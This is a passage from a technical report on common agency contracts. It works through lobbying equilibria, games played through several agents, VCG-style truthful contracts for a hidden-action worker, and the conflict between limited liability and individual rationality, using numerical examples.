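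The ministry keeps the rest, 8 + 7 − 12 = 3. Its income depends on how much the firms' wishes conflict. If they had to divide a fixed sum between them, the ministry would collect all of it. A lobby does not gain from valuing its favourite decision more. If the pair of licences were worth 10 to A instead of 8, the ministry would make the same decision and A would still net 5, but B would net only 2 and the ministry would receive 5.

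### Ten lobbies that offer nothing

*Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show how bad an equilibrium can be if the offers are not truthful. The paper's model has hidden action, but in the example each action leads to its own outcome with certainty, so everyone can tell what the agent did. With 12 lobbies, the example is as follows.

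| | Cost to the politician | Lobbies that value it | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 0 | Ten, at 1 each | 10 |
| Second decision | 0.1 | One, at 1.1 | 1 |
| Third decision | 0.5 | One, at 1.5 | 1 |

Suppose the ten lobbies offer nothing, while each of the other two offers its full value for its favourite decision. The politician would net 1.1 − 0.1 = 1 from the second decision, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 from the third and nothing from the first. He is indifferent between the second and the third, and Alon and colleagues assume he chooses the third, which costs more. Welfare is 1 instead of 10.

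No lobby can do better alone.

- The lobby that wants the third decision nets zero. If it offered less, the politician would take the second decision and it would still net zero. If it offered more, it would pay more than 1.5.
- The lobby that wants the second decision would have to offer more than 1.1 to get it.
- Each of the ten would have to offer more than 1 to get the first decision, which is worth only 1 to it.

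The ten could change the decision by acting together. If each offered 0.11, the politician would net 1.1 from the first decision and take it, and each of the ten would net 0.89. Even two of them could do it by offering 0.51 each, although the other eight would benefit without paying.

The price of anarchy, the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare, is therefore at most 1/10 here. With n lobbies, of which n − 2 want the first decision, the ratio is 1/(n − 2), which is 1/100 for 102 lobbies and tends to zero as n grows. Adding lobbies to the larger side does not make the bad equilibrium easier to escape, because each lobby on that side still compares its own value of 1 with the 1 that the politician already nets.

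The price of stability, which compares welfare in the best equilibrium with the highest possible welfare, is 1 in this example. In one truthful equilibrium, each of the ten lobbies offers 0.1 for the first decision, and the other two lobbies offer the same as before. The politician nets 1 from every decision, and Bernheim and Whinston assume that he chooses the decision with the highest welfare. He earns the same as in the bad equilibrium, so the ten lobbies get the whole gain of 9.

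Truthfulness does not determine how the ten lobbies share the cost. In another equilibrium, one lobby offers 1 and the other nine offer nothing. The lobby that pays nets zero, but it would do no better by withdrawing its offer.

### Agreements that nobody wants to break

The ten lobbies would leave the bad equilibrium if they could talk to one another, and Bernheim and Whinston used this idea to argue for truthful equilibria. They call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group of lobbies can reach a stable agreement on new offers that benefit all its members. An agreement is stable if no smaller group within the group would then want to break it. The strong equilibrium in the example of the two governments is a stricter requirement, because even an unstable agreement counts against an equilibrium.

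An agreement among the ten to offer 0.1 each passes the test. If one of them cut its offer, the politician would return to the third decision and that lobby would lose 0.9. The bad equilibrium is therefore not coalition-proof. Bernheim and Whinston proved that every truthful equilibrium is coalition-proof, and that every coalition-proof equilibrium gives the lobbies the same payoffs as some truthful one. The lobbies only need to be able to talk to each other, and do not have to sign a binding agreement.

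It is not enough to check whether all the lobbies would prefer another equilibrium, as another of their examples shows.

| | Lobby 1 | Lobby 2 | Lobby 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Decision 2 | 16 | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| Decision 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

In one equilibrium, lobby 2 offers 13 for decision 2, lobby 3 offers 13 for decision 3, and lobby 1 offers nothing. The politician takes decision 2. Lobby 1 nets 16, more than it could get from any other decision, so it would object to any change. But lobbies 2 and 3, which net nothing, can agree to each offer 3 for decision 1 and 6 for their own favourite decision. The politician then takes decision 1, each of the two nets 7, and neither can gain by breaking the agreement.

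The proof of efficiency assumes that the lobbies know one another's values, and the remedy for a bad equilibrium assumes that they can communicate. Ten trade associations in one capital city may meet both conditions, but many small consumer groups probably would not. The theory also does not explain who would organise the agreement, given that each lobby would prefer the others to pay.

### Influence and trade policy

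If the politician values every lobby's money equally, he always takes the decision with the highest welfare, and in that sense no lobby has more influence than another. Bernheim and Whinston also considered the case where a unit of spending by lobby i is worth α_i to him, and α_i differs between lobbies. A truthful equilibrium then leads to the decision that maximises Σ_i α_i v_i(a). Suppose lobby 1 values its favourite decision at 6 and lobby 2 values the opposite decision at 4. Lobby 1 prevails if their spending is equally valuable to him, but lobby 2 prevails if its spending is worth twice as much, because 8 exceeds 6.

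Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman applied this model to trade policy in 1994. In their version, owners in some industries organise lobbies that offer the government contributions for every possible set of tariffs and subsidies. The government cares about its contributions plus g times the welfare of all citizens. When the lobbies make truthful offers, it acts as though it gave each citizen who belongs to a lobby a weight of 1 + g and everyone else a weight of g. The tariff τ on an organised industry's product then satisfies

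τ/(1 + τ) = [(1 − k)/(g + k)] × (z/e),

where k is the share of citizens who belong to a lobby, z is the ratio of domestic output to imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to price.

With g = 4, z = 2 and e = 2, the tariff is 33 per cent if very few citizens belong to lobbies, 12.5 per cent if half do, and zero if all do, because the lobbies' demands then cancel out. The lobbies still pay contributions in that case, each to stop the others from getting the tariffs they want. Industries without a lobby fare worse than under free trade, since the government lowers the prices of their products to benefit organised citizens.

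The same efficiency result is less welcome when the principals ought to compete. Suppose two manufacturers of similar products use the same sales agent. A truthful offer pays him a commission equal to the whole margin on each unit, so a manufacturer that charges 10 and has unit costs of 6 pays him 4. The agent then takes into account that promoting one brand reduces sales of the other, and chooses the marketing effort that a cartel would choose. The manufacturers recover the commissions through fixed fees that he pays them. Bernheim and Whinston pointed out that the firms can reach this outcome without any agreement with each other, and that it looks like ordinary competition from outside.

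In 1997, Dixit, Grossman and Helpman extended the model to payments that the parties do not all value equally. They identified three properties of truthful equilibria, to which Boultzis (2020), in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models*, attributes their popularity. These equilibria are easy to calculate, efficient and plausible, since a lobby always has a truthful best reply. The 1997 model assumed that a lobby cares about its own contributions but not those of other lobbies. This assumption fails in Boultzis's example, where states in a federation lobby the central government for money. A state that spends more on lobbying has less to spend on public safety, which also benefits its neighbours. Such spillovers can create a prisoners' dilemma among the states. Boultzis found that truthful equilibria can still be efficient, provided that, for a given decision, no change in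 the offers would benefit the politician and all the lobbies at once. Ko's *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints* shows that the link between truthful equilibria and coalition-proofness also holds when lobbies have limited budgets.

### When several politicians must agree

Most laws need the approval of more than one person or body. *Games Played through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model to several agents. Each lobby offers each agent a payment that depends on what that agent does, and each agent cares only about his own action and income. An efficient equilibrium always exists when there is only one agent or only one principal, but may not exist when there are at least two of each.

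Suppose a reform needs the approval of two chambers. Lobby 1 values the reform at 3 and lobby 2 values the status quo at 2, so the reform is efficient. If one chamber decided alone, lobby 1 would offer it 2 and win. With two chambers, lobby 2 needs to win over only one of them, and it would pay up to 2 to do so. To be safe, lobby 1 would have to pay each chamber 2, for a total of 4, which is more than the reform is worth to it.

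Lobby 1 therefore cannot secure the reform in a pure equilibrium, where no one chooses at random. Prat and Rustichini proved that pure equilibria are always efficient when each agent has two actions and cares only about money, so the reform cannot fail in a pure equilibrium either. Every equilibrium therefore involves chance. In one of them, lobby 1 offers both chambers the same random amount between 0 and 1.5, and lobby 2 picks one chamber at random and offers it a random amount in the same range. We calculate from their formulas that the reform passes about 46 per cent of the time and that average welfare is 2.46 instead of 3. On average, lobby 1 gains nothing, lobby 2 gains 0.5, and the chambers collect the other 1.96.

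The same numbers apply to two sellers who each auction one object. One bidder values the pair at 3 and has no use for a single object, so it has to win both auctions. The other values either object, or both, at 2, so it needs to win only one.

Prat and Rustichini test whether games of this kind have an efficient equilibrium by giving a weight to each principal's possible deviations. For each agent, the total weight on deviations that change his action must be the same for every principal. An efficient equilibrium in pure strategies exists exactly when no such weights make the weighted gains from deviating exceed the weighted losses. In the example, lobby 1 could give up on both chambers, and lobby 2 could win over the first chamber or the second. Giving each of these deviations a weight of 1 meets the condition, because each lobby then changes each chamber's action once. Lobby 1 would lose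 3 and lobby 2 would gain 2 + 2 = 4, so there is no efficient equilibrium in pure strategies. There would be one if lobby 2 valued the status quo at 1.5 or less.

A linear program can find the worst weights, but it has one variable for each pairing of a lobby with a combination of the agents' actions. Each additional agent with two actions doubles the number of variables. With two lobbies and a committee of 20 members who have two actions each, there are about two million.

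Majority voting is even less favourable to efficiency. Suppose three legislators vote on a bill, and lobby 1 values its passage at 100 while lobby 2 values its defeat at 1. No equilibrium exists in which the bill is certain to pass. If one did, lobby 2 would pay nothing and lobby 1 would pay exactly two legislators, because paying fewer would let lobby 2 buy a majority for almost nothing and paying a third would waste money. But the third legislator would then have no offers, so lobby 1 could drop one of the two and win over the third for a penny. Prat and Rustichini take the example from work by Groseclose and Snyder, where the lobbies make their offers one after the other and the first may buy more votes than it needs.

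When each agent has more than two actions, the coordination failures of the single-agent game return. Prat and Rustichini rule these out by considering only weakly truthful equilibria, in which no lobby would be better off with a different outcome after paying what it has offered for that outcome. These equilibria are always efficient, but they do not always exist.

### A laboratory test

Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb (2020), in *Games played through agents in the laboratory*, tested Prat and Rustichini's model in a series of experimental treatments. People played the principals and a computer played the agents, so any departure from the theory had to come from the principals' offers, not from agents who misread them or refused them out of spite.

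The theory predicts that the outcome of a pure equilibrium is efficient, and it predicted very accurately which actions the agents took and which outcomes followed. The offers, however, differed systematically from the equilibrium amounts. Ensthaler and colleagues explain this with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes, and expect others to make them too. In an exact equilibrium, an agent who receives any money is indifferent between two actions, so an offer slightly below the equilibrium amount can lose the decision, while one slightly above it costs little more. People who allow for mistakes therefore have good reason not to offer exactly the equilibrium amount. The model also predicted behaviour in data that had not been used to fit it.

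For lobbying, this evidence supports using the theory to predict decisions more than to predict contributions. It does not show how real agents would behave, since a politician may care about his reputation or refuse money that a computer would accept.

### Payments that depend on the other lobbies' offers

In all these games, a lobby that wants to deter a rival has to pay its deterrent offer in full. Lavi and Shamash (2022), in *Principal-agent VCG contracts*, changed this rule in Prat and Rustichini's model by making the payment to each agent depend on all the principals' offers. The contracts are named after the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each bidder pays the loss that her presence causes the others. Alon and colleagues compare payments under these contracts to a shop's promise to match a competitor's price.

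With the two licences, firm A would pay 1 under the auction rule, because B could have had 7 without A and gets 6. Firm B would pay 2, because A could have had 8 without B and gets 6. Bernheim and Whinston had already noticed that the firms pay these same amounts in the truthful equilibrium. Under the auction rule, A's announcement affects its payment only if it changes the decision, so A does best to announce its true values whatever B does. A firm's best offer under pay-your-bid contracts depends on what its rival offers.

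In the example of the two chambers, such a rule can create a pure equilibrium where there was none. Suppose the lobby with the higher offer in each chamber wins it but pays only the other lobby's offer. Lobby 1 offers each chamber 2, and lobby 2 offers each chamber 1. Lobby 1 wins both, pays 1 to each and nets 1. Lobby 2 could win a chamber by offering more than 2, but it would gain nothing, because it would pay 2 for a status quo that is worth 2 to it. In this equilibrium the reform is certain to pass.

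Lavi and Shamash proved that every game that has an efficient pure equilibrium with ordinary contracts also has one with VCG contracts, and that some games have one only with VCG contracts. The gain does not depend on coincidental payoffs. When a game's payoffs are drawn at random, there is a positive probability that it has an efficient pure equilibrium with VCG contracts but no weakly truthful equilibrium with ordinary ones.

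However, they found that the greatest possible loss of welfare in a pure equilibrium is the same for both types of contract, for any fixed number of principals above one. The 12 lobbies help to explain why. Under the auction rule, the ten can still offer nothing while the other two offer their full values. One of the ten could get the first decision by offering more than 1, but it would then pay the 1 that the others lose, which is all the decision is worth to it.

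The auction rule does make this equilibrium easier to leave. Each of the ten could offer its full value of 1 without risk, because it would never pay more than the decision was worth to it. If all ten did so, the politician would take the first decision and none of them would pay anything. He would accept this because the first decision costs him nothing. If it were costly to him, the payments under the auction rule might not cover his cost.

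## A worker who cannot be charged: truthful contracts and their limit

The lobbies in the previous section could see the decision they were paying for. Alon and colleagues asked whether a version of the auction rule would still work when the principals see only the result of a worker's effort, each principal alone knows her own values, and nobody may charge the worker. They found a rule under which the principals always report truthfully and the worker takes the efficient action. In some cases, however, the rule must either charge the worker or make some principal lose money.

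### A loss without competition

Their case against pay-your-bid contracts includes an example with a single client. Her job is worth 2 to her if it fails and 6 if it succeeds, written (2, 6). As with the two governments, each pair lists failure first.

| | Probability of success | Cost to the worker | Client's expected value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy action | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard action | 1 | 2.35 | 6 | 3.65 |

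The client names a payment for each outcome. Everyone knows that she values each outcome at 2 or more, and the example requires her to offer at least 2 for each. If she offers 2 for both, the worker takes the easy action and she nets 1. To get the hard action, she must pay at least 2.35/0.75 = 3.13 more for success than for failure. Her cheapest such offer is 2 for failure and 5.13 for success, which leaves her with 0.87. She therefore offers 2 for both in every equilibrium, and welfare is 3 instead of 3.65.

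Even the best equilibrium is inefficient, with a price of stability of 3/3.65, or 0.82. Alon and colleagues extend the example to q actions, with a floor of q on the values and bids. The price of stability is then at most (q + 1)/(2q − 1), which is 0.58 for ten actions and tends to 1/2 as q grows. These larger examples use extreme numbers. With ten actions, success is worth more than a billion to the client and the best action costs the worker nearly as much, yet the choice of action changes welfare by less than 9.

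Hidden action and limited liability cause this loss, as they did for the single principal at the start of the report. Competition cannot cause it, because there is only one principal. The floor does not cause it either, because the client would still choose the easy action if she were allowed to offer nothing. She would then net 3 from the easy action and 2.87 from the hard one.

The floor makes the loss look smaller. If we lower her values and the floor by 2, she values the outcomes at (0, 4) and makes the same choice, but welfare is 1 instead of 1.65. With q actions, the same subtraction leaves welfare at 1 when nearly q is possible, so the ratio tends to zero as q grows. Alon and colleagues did not know whether 1/2 was the worst possible limit, and the ratio in this variant falls below it.

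### Payments that depend on everyone's reports

Under a pay-your-bid contract, a principal uses the same offer to tell the worker what she wants and to set what she pays, so she has a reason to understate her values. Alon and colleagues propose a scheme that separates the two. They suggest that an online labour market could run it, since the market already mediates between the clients and the freelancer and controls how prices are set. The game has four steps.

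1. The platform publishes a rule that fixes each principal's payment t_i(b, o) for every set of reports b and every outcome o.
2. Each principal i reports a value b_i(o) for every outcome. She may lie.
3. The worker sees the reports and chooses an action that nobody else sees.
4. An outcome occurs, and the principals pay according to the rule.

Everyone knows the worker's possible actions, the cost and outcome probabilities of each, and the range of values that each principal might have. Only principal i knows her actual values v_i. A contract is truthful if reporting v_i is her best choice whatever the others report. This is stricter than in the previous section, where a truthful offer could differ from a lobby's values by a fixed amount.

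Let W_a(b) be the reported welfare of action a, the expected sum of the reported values minus c(a). Let W_a(b_(−i)) be the same quantity without principal i's report. We call this the others' welfare, although it also includes the worker's cost. A contract belongs to the family of incomplete-information VCG contracts if it meets two conditions.

- For any reports b, the worker does best to take the action a*(b) with the highest reported welfare.
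- Principal i's expected payment for that action is h_i(b_(−i)) − W_a*(b)(b_(−i)), where h_i may depend on the others' reports but not on her own.

To see why these contracts are truthful, suppose principal i's report leads the worker to take action a. The principal then gets E_a[v_i] − h_i + W_a(b_(−i)). The first and last terms add up to the welfare of action a, calculated with her true values and the others' reports. Her report affects this sum only through the worker's choice of a. If she reports her true values, the worker chooses the action that maximises the sum, so no lie can do better, even if the others lie.

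Suppose a worker can be careless at no cost and succeed half the time, or careful at a cost of 1 and always succeed. If failure is worth nothing, careful work is efficient when success is worth at least 2 in total. Client 1 values success at 3 and client 2 values it at 1, so careful work yields 4 − 1 = 3 and careless work yields 2.

Without client 1, the highest welfare that client 2 and the worker could have is h_1 = 0.5. Client 1's expected payment is h_1 minus their welfare from the work chosen, which is 0.5 − (1 − 1) = 0.5 for careful work and 0 for careless work. She nets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 by telling the truth, and would net 1.5 if she understated her value enough to get careless work. If success were worth only 0.5 to her, careless work would be efficient and she would net 0.25 by telling the truth. Exaggerating her value to get careful work would net her 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

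### Why there are no other truthful contracts

Alon and colleagues proved that every truthful contract under which the worker maximises reported welfare belongs to this family. The proof requires each principal's set of possible values to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

Take any such contract and fix the reports of everyone but principal i. Let h_i be principal i's expected payment plus the others' welfare from the action the worker takes. We can always define h_i this way, so we only need to prove that it does not depend on principal i's own report.

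Convexity ensures that every point on the straight line between any two reports a principal could make is a set of values she might really have. The reported welfare of each action changes at a constant rate along the line, so the worker switches actions at only a few points. Between two switches, every report leads to the same action. If h_i varied there, the principal would always make the report with the lowest payment, and the contract would not be truthful.

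At a switch, the two actions yield the same reported welfare. If h_i were higher on one side, a principal whose true values lay just on that side could report values just on the other, losing almost no welfare and saving the whole difference in h_i. Truthfulness therefore rules out a jump as well, so h_i is the same for both reports.

Alon and colleagues derive the result from a lemma in Holmstrom's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), which covers the general case without counting switches. Groves' scheme is the general form of the auction rule and ties each person's payment to the others' reported welfare. Holmstrom proved that it is the only truthful and efficient scheme if the possible values are smoothly connected, and gave an example where they are not and the scheme is not unique.

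### From the average payment to the payment for each outcome

The definition determines only what each principal pays on average. The platform still has to set the payment for each outcome so that the worker chooses the right action.

For given reports, we can split any payment rule into a fixed part and a part that varies with the outcome. Let w_i(o) be principal i's payment after outcome o minus her lowest payment after any outcome, so that w_i(o) is never negative. The fixed part does not affect the worker's choice. The sum of the w_i must therefore be an aggregate contract that would by itself induce a*(b). The fixed part then has to bring the average payment to the required level, which gives

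t_i(b, o) = h_i(b_(−i)) − W_a*(b)(b_(−i), w_i) + w_i(o).

Here the middle term is the welfare of the chosen action if principal i's values were w_i. Alon and colleagues proved that a contract belongs to the family exactly when its payments have this form. The platform chooses the functions h_i, which determine how much each principal pays on average, and the w_i, which determine how her payments vary with the outcome.

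With the two clients above, the cheapest non-negative contract that gets careful work pays (0, 2), because half the difference between the two payments must cover the worker's cost of 1. Suppose client 1 provides all the variation, so w_1 = (0, 2) and w_2 = (0, 0). With h_1 = 0.5, her payments are (−1.5, 0.5). Her average payment for careful work is 0.5, as required, but the worker owes her 1.5 if the job fails.

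### The auction-inspired contract

One simple choice is to use each principal's report as her w_i. The reports add up to a contract that induces a*(b), because a worker who collected all the reported value would choose the action with the highest reported welfare. If h_i is also the highest welfare that the others could have without principal i, the formula becomes

t_i(b, o) = max_a W_a(b_(−i)) − W_a*(b)(b) + b_i(o).

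Alon and colleagues call this the auction-inspired contract. On average, each principal pays her externality, the loss she causes the others, as under the auction rule. Her expected payoff is the highest welfare with her values minus the highest welfare without them. This difference is never negative because her values are never negative, so the contract is individually rational, meaning no principal expects to lose by taking part.

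For the two clients, it gives the following payments.

| | After failure | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 (values success at 3) pays | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Client 2 (values success at 1) pays | −1 | 0 |
| The worker receives in total | −3.5 | 0.5 |

If the worker is careful, he gets 0.5 and bears a cost of 1, so he loses 0.5 overall. If he is careless, he loses 1.5 on average. He therefore prefers to be careful once he has accepted the job, but he would rather not have accepted it.

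The worker does worse if client 2 also values success at 3. Each client alone would want careful work, so neither changes what the worker does or has an externality to pay for. Both pay him nothing after success and charge him 3 after failure. Each client's payment treats his cost as already covered by the other. Alon and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that if no principal's presence imposes a loss on the others, every expected payment is zero. Under limited liability, the agent could then be paid nothing for any outcome of the efficient action, so he would not take that action if it cost him anything.

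Hidden action adds to the shortfall in pay that could already arise under Lavi and Shamash's contracts for visible actions. A client who can see careful work needs to pay only 1 for it, but a client who sees only the outcome and cannot charge the worker for failure must pay 2.

With only one client, the auction-inspired contract amounts to selling the project to the worker. If the client values success at 3, the price is the highest achievable welfare, 2, and the formula gives the worker payments of −2 for failure and 1 for success.

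Under a truthful contract, no principal can gain by lying alone, but two can still gain by lying together. Suppose two clients value success at 0.5 each. Careless work is efficient, and each client nets 0.25. If both report a value of 3, they get careful work, pay nothing on average and net 0.5 each. The worker loses because he bears the cost of the work. In the previous section, by contrast, truthful equilibria survived private agreements among the lobbies.

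### The clash between the two protections

Alon and colleagues proved that in some settings no choice of h_i and w_i avoids the worker's losses without making a principal lose money instead. Their proof uses only one client and the worker who can be careful or careless.

Suppose first that she values success at 3 and failure at nothing. Careful work yields welfare of 2 and careless work yields 1.5, so the contract must induce careful work. The worker prefers it only if

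t(S) − 1 ≥ 1/2 t(S) + 1/2 t(F),

where t(S) is the payment after success and t(F) the payment after failure. This means that t(S) must exceed t(F) by at least 2. Under limited liability t(F) is at least zero, so t(S) is at least 2. Careful work always succeeds, so t(S) is also the expected payment. By the definition of the family, the expected payment is h minus the others' welfare. There are no other principals, so the others' welfare is just the worker's cost with a minus sign, and the expected payment is h + 1. Hence h is at least 1.

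Now suppose that both outcomes are worth nothing to her. Careless work is then efficient, and her expected payment for it is h − 0. Since h cannot depend on her own report, she still pays at least 1 for something worthless to her, so the contract is not individually rational. Every truthful contract that gets the efficient action belongs to the family, so none of them is individually rational.

We can see why from a client who values success at just over 2. Careful work is barely efficient for her, and limited liability means that she must pay at least 2 for it, which leaves her with almost nothing. If she reported zero instead, she would get careless work, worth 1 to her on average. She will report truthfully only if reporting zero carries a charge of at least 1, which a client who really values everything at zero must then pay too.

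The platform can keep either protection if it gives up the other. With h = 1, it can use payments of (0, 2) for careful work and a flat payment of 1 for careless work. The worker never owes anything, but any client for whom the highest possible welfare is below 1 loses money. With h = 0, it can use payments of (−1, 1) for careful work and no payment for careless work. No client loses money, but the worker owes 1 if a careful job fails. Careful work never fails, so he would pay only if he had been careless. The threat of this charge makes him as willing to be careful as careless, and he breaks even either way.

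Outside money would also solve the problem. The client could pay 1 after success and the platform could add another 1, so the worker would receive (0, 2). The client would report truthfully, since careful work would cost her exactly what it costs the worker. The platform would lose 1 on every careful job.

In earlier sections, forbidding any individual principal from charging the agent had very different effects from forbidding only a negative total payment. But Alon and colleagues showed that their results here are the same under either rule. With one client, the two rules are identical.

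According to *Technical Note—Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023), every common agency setting has a truthful contract that maximises welfare. In some settings, however, no such contract is individually rational for the principals while also giving the worker limited liability.

### The comparison with a buyer and a seller

A well-known result about trade has the same structure. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it, where each privately knows what it is worth to them. Trade is efficient when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They proved that, if the ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them can occur, any bargaining procedure that always leads to efficient trade must need an outside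 subsidy, give somebody a reason to lie, or leave somebody expecting to lose by taking part.

If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the subsidy needed for efficient trade is 1/6, which equals the whole expected gain from that trade. Without a subsidy, the best procedure lets the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and it achieves 84 per cent of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that this result is achieved by a simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which the buyer and seller each name a price and trade at the average of the two if the buyer's is higher.

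Alon and colleagues compare the worker to the organiser of such a trade and the principals to the traders. The organiser would have to add money, and under the auction-inspired contract the worker does so by working for less than his cost.

The worker's problem is harder in one respect, because it arises even when only one person has private values. If everyone knew what the object was worth to the seller, a price equal to that value would lead to efficient trade, since the buyer would accept it exactly when she valued the object more. The worker's cost is public, and a fee of 1 for careful work would work just as well if the client could see whether he was careful. She cannot, so she has to pay him 2. For clients who value success between 2 and 4, careful work is efficient but not worth paying 2 for.

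The two theorems also use different standards of truthfulness. Alon and colleagues require that telling the truth be best whatever the others report. Myerson and Satterthwaite require only that it be best on average if the other person is truthful, and their impossibility result is stronger because it holds even under this weaker standard. They credit Vickrey with an earlier impossibility result for the stricter standard. In the example with one client, the two standards coincide because there are no other reports for her to be uncertain about, so the clash would remain under the weaker standard.

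### Settings where both protections are possible

Both impossibility results depend on which values the parties might have. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, with trade only if both agree, is efficient and needs no subsidy.

The same is true of the worker if the client's value for success can only be 0 or 5. The platform can charge nothing for a report of 0 and set payments of (0, 2) for a report of 5. A client with a value of 5 then nets 3 by telling the truth and 2.5 by lying, while a client with a value of 0 nets nothing by telling the truth and loses 2 by lying. In this contract h is 0 for one report and 1 for the other, so the contract is outside the family, as Holmstrom's condition allows. If every value between 0 and 5 were possible, a client with a value of 3 would report 0,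 because she would net 1.5 from careless work and 1 from careful work.

If everyone knows the principals' values exactly, both protections are always possible. Alon and colleagues point out that each principal can pay her full value for whatever outcome occurs. The worker then collects all the welfare and chooses the efficient action, and each principal breaks even.

A lower bound on the values can be enough even when the values are private. In the first example, the client valued both outcomes at 2 or more. Even a client with the lowest possible values, (2, 2), can pay up to 2 without losing money, so h can be as high as 2. To get the hard action without charging the worker, h must be at least 0.78, because the cheapest non-negative contract for it pays 3.13 and the action costs him 2.35. Any h between these limits works. The contract for the hard action at each limit is as follows.

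| h | Payment after failure | Payment after success | Client nets | Worker nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0 | 3.13 | 2.87 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 4.35 | 1.65 | 2 |

If the client's report makes the easy action efficient, she pays a flat h. If she reported (2, 2), she would get the easy action and net 3 − h, 0.65 less than by telling the truth at either limit. Welfare is 3.65 in both rows, so h affects only how the client and the worker divide it. Alon and colleagues chose h = 2, and h = q in the version with q actions, where welfare also rises to its maximum.

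The client does better here than with a pay-your-bid contract subject to the floor, where she nets 1. But if she could hire the worker without the platform and pay him nothing, she would net 3. Individual rationality guarantees only that she does at least as well as if she got nothing. In many jobs, a client who stayed off the platform would still benefit from whatever the worker did for the others, so she might prefer to stay off even when the contract is individually rational.

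Both protections are also possible for the 12 lobbies in the previous section. Only one lobby wants each costly decision, so the auction-inspired charge to that lobby covers the politician's cost. Everyone can tell which decision he took, so covering his cost is also enough to induce it. An algorithm can test whether any given setting allows both protections.

Where the two protections are incompatible with the highest welfare, the platform could keep the protections and accept lower welfare. Alon and colleagues left open how much of the highest welfare such a contract could guarantee. For a single client, we can work out the answer from the examples above.

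If a client might value everything at zero, she must be able to report zero and pay nothing. Every client can therefore get the free action at no charge. With values of (0, 4) and no floor, the client in the first example would net 1 this way and at most 0.87 from any non-negative contract that induced the hard action, so she would always choose the free action. With q actions, the same choice can leave welfare at 1 when the highest possible is nearly q, so no truthful contract with both protections can guarantee much more than 1/q of the highest welfare.

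A guarantee of 1/q is still possible. The platform can ask the client for her values and use whichever non-negative contract is best for her, so she has no reason to lie. Dütting and colleagues report that even the best linear contract always leaves a single principal with at least 1/q of the highest possible welfare, and welfare is at least what she keeps. With several principals, a contract that is best for one may be bad for another, so this solution does not carry over.

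## Three clients and one contractor: the algorithm that tests for a truthful contract

A platform cannot always combine truthful reports and the efficient action with protection for both sides. It was impossible in the example of the worker who could be careful or careless, but possible in the example of the client who valued every outcome at 2 or more. Alon and colleagues found a condition that determines when it is possible, an algorithm that checks the condition, and another that computes the payments when it holds.

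One of their examples has three clients, two actions and two outcomes. Suppose the clients share a contractor who can do a job in a standard or a thorough way. The standard way costs him nothing and always leads to outcome 1. The thorough way costs him 1 and leads to outcome 2 with probability 0.75 and to outcome 1 otherwise. Everyone knows that each client values each outcome at between 10 and 15, but only the client herself knows her exact values. The clients report the following values.

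| | Value of outcome 1 | Value of outcome 2 | Expected value of thorough work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 11 | 13 | 12.5 |
| Client 2 | 12 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Client 3 | 10 | 11 | 10.75 |
| Total | 33 | 38 | 36.75 |

Standard work yields welfare of 33 and thorough work yields 36.75 − 1 = 35.75, so thorough work is efficient.

### The most a client can pay

Under any truthful contract that gets the contractor to take the efficient action, client i's expected payment is h_i(b_(−i)) − W_a*(b)(b_(−i)), as in the previous section. A truthful client's expected value minus this payment is therefore the highest possible welfare minus h_i.

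Individual rationality requires this difference to be at least zero whatever her values are. But h_i cannot depend on her own report, so it must be low enough for the least favourable values she might have. Let H_i(b_(−i)) be the lowest level to which the highest welfare could fall if her values varied over their whole range while the others' reports stayed the same. Then h_i can be at most H_i, and her expected payment can be at most

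M_i(b) = H_i(b_(−i)) − W_a*(b)(b_(−i)).

We call M_i(b) her cap. A contract in the family is individually rational exactly when no client's expected payment exceeds her cap for any set of reports.

When a client's lowest possible value is the same for every outcome, and she could have that value for all of them at once, her cap equals that value plus her externality, the loss she causes the others. Client 1's lowest value is 10. Without her, thorough work would yield welfare of 23.25 and standard work 22, so the contractor would do thorough work anyway. Her externality is therefore zero and her cap is 10. The same is true of clients 2 and 3.

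If a client might value every outcome at zero, her cap equals her externality. The auction-inspired contract already charges her that amount, so no truthful, efficient and individually rational contract can charge her more.

### The least the contractor must receive

Under limited liability, payments to the contractor cannot be negative. Let k(a) be the lowest expected payment that can get him to take action a under this constraint. A single principal solves the same problem for a given action, so k(a) can be computed with a linear program from the first section.

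To get thorough work, the clients must together pay at least 4/3 more for outcome 2 than for outcome 1, because 0.75 of the difference has to cover the contractor's cost of 1. The cheapest contract is (0, 4/3), with outcome 1 listed first, and it costs the clients 1 on average. This minimum equals the contractor's cost because standard work never produces outcome 2. For the careful worker, the minimum was 2 and the cost was 1, because a careless worker also succeeded half the time.

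### When the caps cover the floor

Alon and colleagues proved that a truthful, welfare-maximising contract with limited liability and individual rationality exists exactly when

k(a*(b)) ≤ Σ_i M_i(b)

for every set of reports b that the clients could make.

The condition is necessary because the clients' expected total payment has both a lower and an upper bound. Under limited liability, their payments add up to a contract that has no negative payments and induces a*(b), so the expected total is at least k(a*(b)). Individual rationality limits each client's expected payment to M_i(b), so the expected total is at most the sum of these caps.

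To prove that the condition is also sufficient, we can build the contract. Given the reports b, let w be the cheapest non-negative contract that induces a*(b), and write k for its expected cost. Give client i a share x_i of it, so that the shares add up to 1 and no client's part x_i·k exceeds her cap. Shares in proportion to the caps always work when the condition holds. Client i then pays

t_i(b, o) = M_i(b) − x_i·k + x_i·w(o).

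This contract has all the required properties.

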